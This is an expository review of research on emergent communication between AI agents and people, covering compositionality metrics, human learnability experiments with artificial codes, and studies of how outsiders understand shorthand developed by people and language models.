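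*Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?* (Kato, Ueda and Miyao, 2025) tested how far this result holds. The receivers' memory was a stack, so they could add an item to the top, remove items from the top, or read them. The timing of these steps determined which symbols a receiver combined. One type of receiver learned when to take each step, another always processed the symbols in order, and a third drew the strength of each step at random, so it could group the same message differently each time it read it.

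In the first experiment, the sender had to describe strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "([])". With one type of bracket, a receiver only needs to count the open brackets, and the random receivers did reasonably well. With four or nine types, the receiver also has to remember the order in which the brackets were opened, and the random receivers tended to do worse than the others.

In the second experiment, the objects were lists of attributes, either two with 64 values each or four with eight. The random receivers still tended to have the highest accuracy on new objects. This makes sense because a list of attributes has no phrases to get wrong. In code C, where each symbol names one color or shape, a reader could group the symbols in any way and still recover the object. People may therefore be able to read a code even if receivers succeed with it by grouping symbols at random.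 But a researcher can't infer that a code has phrases from the success of a receiver built to use phrase structure.

Kato and colleagues also had the receivers predict each symbol from the ones before it. As training went on, the random receivers got better at predicting messages about training objects but worse at predicting those about new objects, though they could still identify the new objects from the messages. The researchers take this as a sign that such a receiver would have to make a mental effort that people usually avoid. But they measured a network's predictions and did not ask any people to read the messages.

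## Does a high compositionality score mean that people can learn the code?

Few researchers have tested whether the codes that score high are also the ones people can learn. Perkins (2021), in *Neural Networks Can Understand Compositional Functions That Humans Do Not*, tested this with codes he generated himself, so he knew how each one worked. He computed the codes' usual compositionality scores, trained networks to produce them, and paid people to learn them.

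### Six codes with a known structure

Each attribute value, such as red or circle, has a "word", a short string of letters. In a small version with three attributes, one object has the words dad, acb and bba. The table shows its message in each code, and the messages for two objects that each differ from it in one attribute.

| Code | Original object | Third attribute changed | Second attribute changed |
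|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | dadacbbba | dadacbcca | dadcabbba |
| Permuted letters | aabdcdabb | aacdcdacb | acbdadabb |
| Reordered blocks | dadacbbba | ccadadacb | dadcabbba |
| Running sum | ddccabcdd | ddccabdbb | ddcaabcdd |
| Projection | debebbaad | bdbcabaad | dbbcabcad |
| Holistic | adbeddade | beaadaeba | beaceaddb |

- Concatenation joins the words in a fixed order.
- The permuted code rearranges the letters of every concatenated message in the same way. Changing the third attribute still turns the same two b's into c's, but they are now the third and eighth letters.
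- Reordered blocks keep the words whole, but the value of the last attribute determines their order. Perkins compares this to French, where the adjective "neuve" follows its noun and "nouvelle" comes before it.
- The running sum counts a, b, c and d as 0 to 3 and starts again at 0 after 3. Each new letter is the old letter plus the new letter before it. Changing one word can therefore change every letter after it.
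- Projection writes the message as a row of zeros and ones, multiplies it by a fixed random matrix, and takes the letter with the largest number in each place.
- The holistic code gives every object a random message.

Perkins chose the projection and the running sum because they resemble what networks do internally. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix, and a recurrent network combines each step with the one before it. He expected networks to learn such codes easily and people to find them hard to understand.

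### The "Secret Spy Codes" game

Perkins recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Players saw a colored shape and had to type its code. They could switch to a training panel that showed other shapes with their codes. The panel left out three combinations of color and shape, so a player might see a red circle and a blue triangle but never a red triangle. To get those three combinations right, the player had to work out how the code combined its parts.

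Each game had 50 questions and started with only two objects. The game added another object every eight questions, and players could also add or remove objects themselves. Correct answers earned more points when more objects were in play, and players with more points were paid more. Perkins had first offered a flat rate, but players soon learned to type nonsense and finish quickly.

People found it hard to learn even a few new words, so Perkins used only two attributes and ran two versions. One used English abbreviations such as "red", "grn" and "tri", with five colors and five shapes. The other used random two-letter words, with three colors and three shapes.

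Here is how three of the codes might look with English abbreviations. In this example, the shape comes first for boxes and the color comes first for circles.

| Object | Concatenation | Permuted letters | Reordered blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | redcir | cdrier | redcir |
| red box | redbox | bdroex | boxred |
| green circle | grncir | cngirr | grncir |
| green box | grnbox | bngorx | boxgrn |
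| Topographic similarity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Permuting the letters leaves topographic similarity at 1, because two messages still differ in as many places as before. Reordering the blocks lowers it to 0.5, because "redcir" and "boxred" share a word but have no letter in the same place. But "boxred" is much easier for an English speaker to understand than "bdroex".

### Scores, people and networks side by side

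Perkins computed topographic similarity, the two disentanglement scores, a version of tree reconstruction error, and a faster variant of residual entropy. Only concatenation and the permuted code scored as compositional.

He also trained two-layer LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, to produce each code and counted the training steps they needed to get 80% of the letters right. The table gives this number as a multiple of the steps needed for concatenation. For people, the table gives the share of the three held-out objects that they got right.

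| Code | Scores | People, English abbreviations | People, random words | Network's learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | high | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 1 |
| Permuted letters | high | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Reordered blocks | low | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 0.06 ± 0.06 | 1.4 |
| Running sum | low | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 4.6 |
| Projection | low | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 1.9 |
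| Holistic | low | not tested | not tested | over 20 |

With English abbreviations, the compositionality scores matched people's performance on three of the five codes, but not on the other two. The permuted code scored high, but people got only about a fifth of the new objects right. The reordered blocks scored low, but people did about as well with them as with plain concatenation.

The network learned the permuted code as fast as concatenation, so a code that is easy for a network is not necessarily easy for a person. This matters for studies that use new networks as stand-ins for outside learners, such as the imitation experiments of Cheng and colleagues. The results fit Perkins's other predictions less well. Perkins expected the running sum to suit the LSTM and the reordered blocks to be hard, but the LSTM took nearly five times as long to learn the running sum and only 1.4 times as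 long to learn the reordered blocks. A simpler feed-forward network did take seven times as long to learn the reordered blocks.

Perkins reports residual entropy, where 0 is best, for a smaller set of objects. Concatenation and the permuted code both scored 0, the running sum 0.08, the reordered blocks 0.23, the projection 0.48 and the holistic code 0.50. The running sum therefore scored better than the reordered blocks, although people could write hardly any new messages correctly with the running sum and got most of them right with the reordered blocks. In another test, which used messages of ten binary symbols for 25 objects, every code scored 0, including the holistic one. Perkins suggests that long messages can be split in so many ways that one of them always gives a score of 0.

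### How much weight the experiment can bear

Between 15 and 21 people learned each code, and each person's result depends on only three objects. If the ± figures are 95% ranges, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the gap between concatenation and the permuted code is between about 0.1 and 0.7, so its direction is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Perkins also left out players who earned fewer than 50 points. If more people gave up on the harder codes, the averages for those codes are too high.

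The test measured how well people write the code, which is a different skill from reading it. Two words have only two possible orders, so a player who knew the abbreviations and guessed the order would get about half of the reordered messages right. The result of 0.7 ± 0.2 barely rules out guessing, so we can't tell whether people learned the rule for the order. A reader would not need that rule, since "boxred" and "redbox" are equally clear.

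The reordered blocks were easy only because people already knew the words. When the words were random, people got 6% of the new objects right with reordered blocks and 20% with plain concatenation. The symbols of an emergent protocol are always unfamiliar, so the experiment is weak evidence that low-scoring agent codes may be readable. It is better evidence that a high score doesn't guarantee that people can learn a code. Plain concatenation had a near-ideal structure and only six random words to learn, but people still got most new objects wrong after about 17 minutes.

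The codes people tried were also smaller than the ones Perkins scored, which had five attributes with ten values each. Five words can appear in 120 orders and two words in only two, so reordering the blocks probably lowers the scores more in the larger version. Perkins also generated all the codes himself, so the experiment does not show how often agents develop similar ones.

Perkins proposed the codes as a benchmark for finding networks that learn more like people. His own network, which tends to treat groups of letters as movable words, took 1.27 times as long to learn the reordered blocks as concatenation, while an LSTM took 1.8 times as long. But his network also learned the running sum and the projection faster than the LSTM did, and people could barely make sense of those codes. A network that learned like people could give researchers a quick first check of readability, but it is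 not clear that Perkins's network is closer to people than the LSTM is.

### Ways of combining meanings that the scores miss

Reordering words is only one of the features of human languages that lower most compositionality scores. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) calls a code trivially compositional if the meaning of a message is simply the overlap of the meanings of its parts. For example, a blue circle is anything that is both blue and a circle. But a good cook is not simply someone who is both good and a cook, because the meaning of "good", like that of "big", depends on what it describes.

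They wrote nine codes for objects with a color and a shape. One was trivially compositional, six combined meanings in other ways, and two (one holistic, one random) had no structure. Four of the six are:

- Order-sensitive: the message dd means a blue square, because d means blue in first place and square in second. Code A works the same way.
- Negation: x means box, and a circle is "not box", written !x. With a for blue, a blue circle is a!x. The symbol "!" does not stand for any color or shape.
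- Context-sensitive: the sender says only what the receiver needs. For a blue square it sends e if only the color matters, c if only the shape matters, and ec if both do.
- Entangled: each symbol depends on both color and shape, as in the difference-and-sum code of Kharitonov and Baroni.

They then applied seven measures, including topographic similarity, context independence, both disentanglement scores and a receiver's accuracy on new objects. Most detected compositionality only in the simplest of the six codes, such as negation and the order-sensitive code. Tree reconstruction error was the only measure that detected it in all six.

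This version of tree reconstruction error passed each part through a learned matrix before adding the parts together, which is a more flexible rule than adding them position by position. When Korbak and colleagues replaced the matrices with a small neural network, even the random and holistic codes scored well, which fits Andreas's point that a completely unrestricted rule can reproduce any code.

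No one tried to learn these nine codes, but we can guess how people would do with some of them. People should find the context-sensitive code natural, since we also leave out what a listener doesn't need. They would probably struggle with the entangled code, where they have to do arithmetic to find a color. Both codes rate low on compositionality by most of the scores and high by tree reconstruction error, so a researcher couldn't use either result to determine which of the two a person could use.

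Synonyms can also hide a code's structure by lowering its topographic similarity. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) describes a re-analysis of an earlier simulation in which structure had seemed unrelated to generalization, and attributes that result to the score rather than the codes.

### When the score follows the agents' agreement with each other

With photographs, a rise in topographic similarity may partly reflect how the agents represent the images. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of agents to tell apart photographs of the same category. Each agent processed the photographs with the same pretrained image network, followed by its own trainable layer. They measured agreement between representations as Bouchacourt and Baroni had.

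As in that earlier study, the sender and receiver came to agree with each other while both drifted away from the image network. Across training runs, the agents' agreement with each other correlated with topographic similarity at 0.838. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that a receiver can match the sender's representations more easily when the messages are well structured. They therefore regard topographic similarity as an indirect measure of the agents' agreement, and warn that if the score changes after a change to the training, the cause may be a change in this agreement.

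They then added a penalty that kept both agents' representations close to the image network's and to each other's. The drift stopped, topographic similarity went up, and the agents did as well in their game as before. To see whether the messages had become more useful, the researchers tested the agents on Winoground, a set of image pairs whose captions use the same words in different arrangements, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". Agents with the higher score did no better on these pairs. They could still tell apart images of random noise more often than chance, so their messages probably still relied partly on features that mean nothing to people.

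The Winoground result is not very surprising, because the game never rewarded the agents for describing who did what to whom. But it shows that researchers can raise the score without making the messages more expressive. The correlation with agreement cannot show which causes the other. The study also did not ask people to read any messages.

The same study found that topographic similarity predicted the agents' success on new photographs, with a correlation of 0.856, but *Emergent Communication* had found no such link in its image games. How well the score predicts even the agents' own performance in image games therefore seems to depend on the setup.

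### What the scores are good for

Most researchers who use these scores want to study how structure arises in a language, and the scores have advantages for that purpose. A program can compute most of them for hundreds of training runs, whereas Perkins had to design a game, pay the players and remove those who typed nonsense. Boldt and Mortensen argue that metrics make hypotheses testable and allow comparison with earlier work. Toolkits such as EGG, which is widely used for these games, include common scores, so different groups can use the same implementation.

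They also distinguish such measures of one property from evaluation metrics, which rank codes by overall quality or usefulness, and find that the field has very few evaluation metrics. A compositionality score doesn't measure usefulness to people, so any claim about usefulness comes from the researcher. Korbak and colleagues, for example, write only of the "conjectured interpretability" of compositional representations. Researchers go wrong when they report a higher score as if it meant a more readable code.

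Experiments with people give the conjecture some support. Raviv, de Heer Kloots and Meyer (2021), in *What makes a language easy to learn?*, taught adults miniature languages that groups of other people had invented in an earlier experiment. Participants learned highly systematic languages faster and more accurately, were better at naming new things in them, and tended to invent the same names as other learners. But languages with only partial structure were no easier to learn than those with little.

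*Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) compares how people, recurrent networks and the language model GPT-3.5 learned ten such languages. The languages describe four shapes moving in different directions, and their structure score is a form of topographic similarity. All three kinds of learner named new scenes more systematically when the score was higher. In a highly structured language, a person and GPT-3.5 both called one new scene "nif-k", and a recurrent network called it "nif-kks". In a language with little structure, the three answers for a new scene were "kokoke", "tik-tik" and "seefe".

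This is the best evidence that a score of this kind can predict how well people learn a code. It seems to conflict with Perkins, who found that people and networks differ. A likely explanation is that people invented all ten languages, and people do not invent languages with permuted letters or running sums. Among codes made of recognizable stems and endings, a higher score may well mean that a code is easier to learn. Agents' codes need not be of this kind, and a score computed from their messages does not show whether they are.

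The result for partly structured languages also suggests that a small increase in topographic similarity may make no difference to a human learner. This could apply to an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 in the studies where agents scored between about 0.1 and 0.4, although the scales are not directly comparable. No study since 2021 appears to have tested this by scoring codes that agents developed and then measuring how well people learn them.

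## Can an outsider read the shorthand that language models develop?

Agents trained from scratch invent symbols that a person without a key can only guess at. Language models have already learned a human language, so the shorthand they use with each other or with a person usually consists of words, or of invented words that sound familiar. An outsider can often work out part of such a message, but may misread a familiar word if the models use it to mean something else.

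### Scores built for meaningless symbols

Suppose a sender describes the four toy objects in English but swaps red with blue and circle with square. It sends "blue square" for the red circle, "blue circle" for the red square, "red square" for the blue circle and "red circle" for the blue square. If we treat each word as a symbol, this code has a topographic similarity of 1 and perfect scores for context independence and both kinds of disentanglement, because these scores don't depend on what the symbols mean in English. Yet an English speaker would pick the wrong object every time, which is worse than guessing.

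Edit distance suits words poorly too, since it puts "couch" much closer to "coach" than to "sofa".

Some researchers now also count invented words. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) treats a word as new if neither a large dictionary database nor a standard language-processing program recognizes it. This catches "blorple" but misses an old word with a new meaning, so the swapped code above would have a new-word rate of zero.

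### Invented names for flags

The experiment was a referential game between vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. The receiver chose among ten pictures, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. In one condition, the sender wrote ordinary English. In another, the researchers told it to invent a concise language for the ten pictures first and then use it.

Fifteen people then took the receiver's place. The pictures were flags that another model had made up, so the sender couldn't simply name a country. The sender was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. None of the receivers in this table, human or model, had seen the invented language:

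| Receiver | Ordinary description, five words | Invented language, one word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, the sender's own model | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Average of four models, including GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| People | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Guessing | 0.10 | 0.10 |

People did about as well as the average model, but much worse than GPT-4o on the invented words. Their score of 0.43 was still four times the chance level, so they could interpret the words to some extent.

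The drop from 0.85 to 0.43 can't all be attributed to the invented language, because the messages also shrank from five words to one. In a separate test with flags, GPT-4o scored 0.94 as a receiver of ordinary five-word descriptions and 0.78 with one-word descriptions. If the two tests are comparable, message length accounts for more than half of GPT-4o's own drop. Showing people ordinary one-word descriptions would have separated the effect of length from the effect of the invented language.

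Even that control would be imperfect, because a tight length limit can be enough to make a model's messages harder to read. When GPT-4o had to describe a flag in one ordinary word, 46% of its words were invented, such as "blorple" and "ragolay", although the instructions had not asked for an invented language. With a limit of two words, it invented none.

People also never saw the sender's dictionary. In one game with real flags, it included these entries:

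- Lionblade: a lion holding a sword.
- Twinstar: two green stars on red, white and black stripes.
- Stripecross: a diagonal black stripe crossing a red background.

Most people could probably find the first flag from its name alone. "Stripecross" is more likely to mislead, since a reader might well look for a cross. But GPT-4o's dictionaries averaged only about 11 entries, roughly one for each picture, and a person could read a whole dictionary in a minute. People scored 0.43 without the dictionary, and they might do very well with it. However, a dictionary made for ten flags would be little help with ten others, because it is mostly a list of names.

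Some invented words give an English speaker no clue to their meaning. For pictures of simple solids, GPT-4o defined "zorp" as a matte cylinder, "plok" as a small cube, and "snarp" as a zorp and a plok close together. On these pictures, model receivers that didn't know the invented language scored 0.30 to 0.40 lower than those that did. For flags, the gap was 0.10 to 0.15.

In another condition, the instructions asked for messages that outsiders would find hard to read, and people did worse with these than with the one-word descriptions.

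The four models (GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Llama 4 Maverick) date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the exact scores may not carry over. The advantage of the sender's own model over people is more likely to last, because two copies of a model share the same associations. Testing messages on another copy of the sender can therefore overstate how readable they are to people. Here, that test would have given a score of 0.71, while people scored 0.43.

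### How people shorten their descriptions

People develop shorthand with each other too, and the experiments on it are older and more thorough. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, had pairs talk about tangrams, figures made from a few simple shapes. One person had to get the other to arrange 12 of them in a given order, and each pair did this six times with the same figures. To identify a figure that looked like someone climbing stairs, one pair needed 54 words in the first round and 11 by the third. In the sixth, the sender said "um, stair climber" and the receiver said "okay".

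Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, replaced the receiver after the sixth round. What the new receiver had been doing until then differed between four conditions, with eight groups in each:

| New receiver during the first six rounds | Sender's words per figure, last round with old receiver | Sender's words per figure, first round with new receiver | Time for that first round |
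|---|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the sender | 9 | 15 | 70 s |
| Watched and listened by video from another room | 11 | 23 | 128 s |
| Listened in the same room, without seeing the figures | 10 | 46 | 217 s |
| Heard nothing | 8 | 30 | 196 s |

People who had heard every word but had not seen the figures did no better than people who had heard nothing. The words of a conversation help little unless the listener also knows what the speakers were referring to.

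The first two rows differ although both groups had the same information. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark attribute the difference to what the sender could assume, since speakers don't usually keep track of what an onlooker has understood. Another reason may be that watching on a screen is less engaging.

Only 2.3% of the placements were wrong, and this rate did not vary significantly between conditions. Senders who met a newcomer went back to longer descriptions, and the newcomers got the figures right. *From partners to populations* (2021) also lists this return to longer descriptions among the classic findings. A live conversation therefore can't show whether an outsider understands the shorthand, because the sender stops using it.

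### What overhearers miss

To test whether outsiders can read the shorthand, a researcher has to give them the original messages without letting them ask questions. Schober and Clark did this in 1989 with people who overheard the tangram task and tried to arrange the figures themselves. The overhearers did worse than the person the sender was talking to, and those who joined in the third round did worse than those who heard everything. *It Couldn’t Help But Overhear* (2024) gives the usual explanation, that the two partners build their understanding together while an overhearer only receives the result. A confused partner can say so, and the sender then tries something else, but a confused overhearer has to rely on the partner to ask.

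The most useful recent experiment of this kind is by Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025). They showed newcomers chat transcripts from earlier games, in which groups of two to six people had described the same 12 tangrams over six rounds. For each transcript, the newcomer chose one of the 12 figures and then learned whether the choice was right.

Sixty newcomers saw transcripts from the first and last rounds of many different games, in random order, and answered correctly 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. In a second experiment with 60 more people, the odds of a correct answer were about a third lower for last-round descriptions than for first-round ones, so the shorthand did become a little harder for outsiders to understand. Descriptions that resembled those of other groups were easier to understand, which suggests that a private name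 like "stair climber" works for strangers because many of them would have thought of it too.

Boyce and colleagues then picked ten games whose players had settled on especially short and unusual names. Each of 196 newcomers went through all 72 transcripts of one game, about half in the original order and the rest in shuffled order. Reading in order multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, and having played in the original game multiplied them by a further 4.4. If people with the shuffled transcripts got 60% right, those who read in order would get about 77%, and the original players about 94%.

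The second gap is harder to interpret than the first. The original players may have tried harder, as Boyce and colleagues point out. They were also talking to other players, while the newcomers clicked through someone else's conversation.

### When a person and a model build the shorthand together

Experiments with language models have mostly measured how well the partners understand each other. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs describe ten tangrams to each other in five rounds, taking turns as sender. Some pairs were two people, some were a person and OpenAI's GPT-5, and some were two copies of GPT-5:

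| Pair | Correct, first round | Correct by the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

The two copies of GPT-5 reached near-perfect accuracy without any shorthand. They repeated long geometric descriptions almost unchanged, while 68% of the descriptions that people gave each other were analogies such as "the ice skater". When GPT-5 was paired with a person, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. With human partners, GPT-5 also showed no sign of being more likely to keep a wording that had worked than one that had failed.

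In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use analogies and to get briefer over time. The mixed pairs then wrote messages as short as those between people, but they were still less accurate and reused fewer of each other's words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions were brief and accurate. Their messages would be the most useful ones to show to outsiders, but Jones and colleagues did not do this. The researchers suggest that partners need similar habits of interpretation to build a shorthand, which is plausible, though the experiment did not measure those habits.

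Language models don't always understand even each other's shorthand. As Jones and colleagues report, Zeng and others (2026) found that pairs of models describing pictures of baskets got less accurate from round to round. One model in each pair was the sender throughout.

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, started from made-up words instead of English. Participants learned arbitrary words, such as "watopo", for 15 of 27 objects that varied in shape, color and number. They then played a referential game with four candidates and could change the words as they played. Fifteen pairs were two people, fifteen were a person and the model Llama 3 70B, and fifteen were two copies of the model. The model had the current word list in its prompt, so it didn't have to memorize the words.

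Pairs of people improved from 52% correct in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Pairs of one person and one model were correct about 66% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Their vocabularies were more like those of two people than those of two models.

The pairs of models tended to use the same word for several objects. In a final test that asked for a word for each of the 27 objects, they used about 17 different words on average, while pairs of people used about 23. Even an outsider who knew the models' whole dictionary could therefore be right at most 62% of the time when choosing among all 27 objects. In the game, there were only four candidates, so it was often clear which object the word referred to.

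Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested only the people and models that had made each code. Higher topographic similarity was associated with more successful communication in all three kinds of pair, but it is unknown whether it would also have helped an outsider.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to develop shorthand, using simulated games in which it described the same four pictures again and again:

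1. At each turn, the sender wrote four different descriptions of the target.
2. A second model guessed the picture from each one.
3. The researchers took the shortest description that had led to a correct guess, and trained the sender to prefer it to any that was longer or had failed.

The trained sender then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages shortened by 41% while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, the messages shortened by 29% and success rose by 27%. Rewarding only success made the messages slightly longer over a game, and rewarding only brevity reduced a simulated listener's success to nearly chance.

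Vaduguru and colleagues call the resulting shorthand "legible to human listeners", but those listeners had played the game from the start, with feedback after every guess. In one game, two of the four photographs showed kites, and the model stopped mentioning the kites because they didn't tell those two pictures apart. That makes sense between partners looking at the same photographs, but a stranger who read the last message later, without the photographs, wouldn't know about the kites, the most obvious thing in the picture.

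### Partner, newcomer, and newcomer with the history

Suppose that a person has used the same assistant for months and the two now communicate in abbreviations. A colleague or an auditor wants to know what the messages mean. Testing the user would show that the code works, and testing a stranger would show whether it is private. Neither would show whether someone could learn it from the record. That takes a third group, which the design of Boyce and colleagues supplies:

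1. Have the person and the agent play repeated rounds with the same objects, and save every message, target and answer.
2. Take the person's own answers in the last round as the partner's score.
3. Show the agent's last-round messages, with the same candidates, to newcomers who have seen nothing else.
4. Show them to other newcomers who have first read the earlier rounds in order, with the correct answers.

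If the user gets 90% right and newcomers without the history get 85%, the code is hardly private. If newcomers get 40% without the history and 85% with it, the code is private, but they can learn it from the history. If the history raises their score only from 40% to 45%, it isn't enough. By asking questions, the user may have learned something that an onlooker can't pick up, or the meaning may depend on something outside the history, such as notes the assistant keeps about the user.

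Interpreting these numbers requires three controls. The messages have to stay fixed, since a sender that knows it has a new reader may explain more. All three groups need the same objects, because in Boyce and colleagues' experiments the choice of figure mattered more than who was reading. Newcomers should also see the first-round messages, because a low score can mean that the agent describes things badly. GPT-5 and its human partners got only 54% right in their first round, before any shorthand existed.

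People who read a long history get used to the figures as well as the code. To separate these effects, a fourth group could read a different pair's descriptions of the same figures. Any advantage that readers of the original history had over this group would come from knowing the original pair's code.

These are the groups that each experiment covered:

| Experiment | Who made the shorthand | Partner | Newcomer | Newcomer with history |
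|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyce and colleagues | People | yes | yes | yes |
| Carmeli and colleagues | GPT-4o, on instruction | models only | yes | models only, with the dictionary |
| Jones and colleagues | People, GPT-5, mixed pairs | yes | no | no |
| Kouwenhoven and colleagues | People, Llama 3, mixed pairs | yes | no | no |
| Vaduguru and colleagues | A trained model, with human listeners | yes | no | no |

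The evidence is against using a model as the newcomer, although that would be cheaper. A copy of the sender can overestimate how well people would do, as happened with the flags. When Boyce and colleagues tried an adapted version of the image network CLIP, its confidence in the right figure correlated only weakly (0.33) with how often people chose that figure. A model may also fail to learn from the history. According to *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), none of the vision-language models tested improved consistently as they read more conversations between the same two people about the same objects. A test with such a model would make the history look useless even when a person could learn the code from it.

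No 2026 study appears to have compared all three groups on a code that a person and a language model developed together. Designers are already interested in such codes. *Private Etymology* (August 2026) is about how symbols shared by one person and an AI system could become a lasting part of their relationship and change over time. Testing such a code would be harder than testing one from a 50-round game, because newcomers can't read months of conversation first. Researchers would have to choose excerpts, or have the agent write a glossary and check whether newcomers who read it score nearly as well as the partner.
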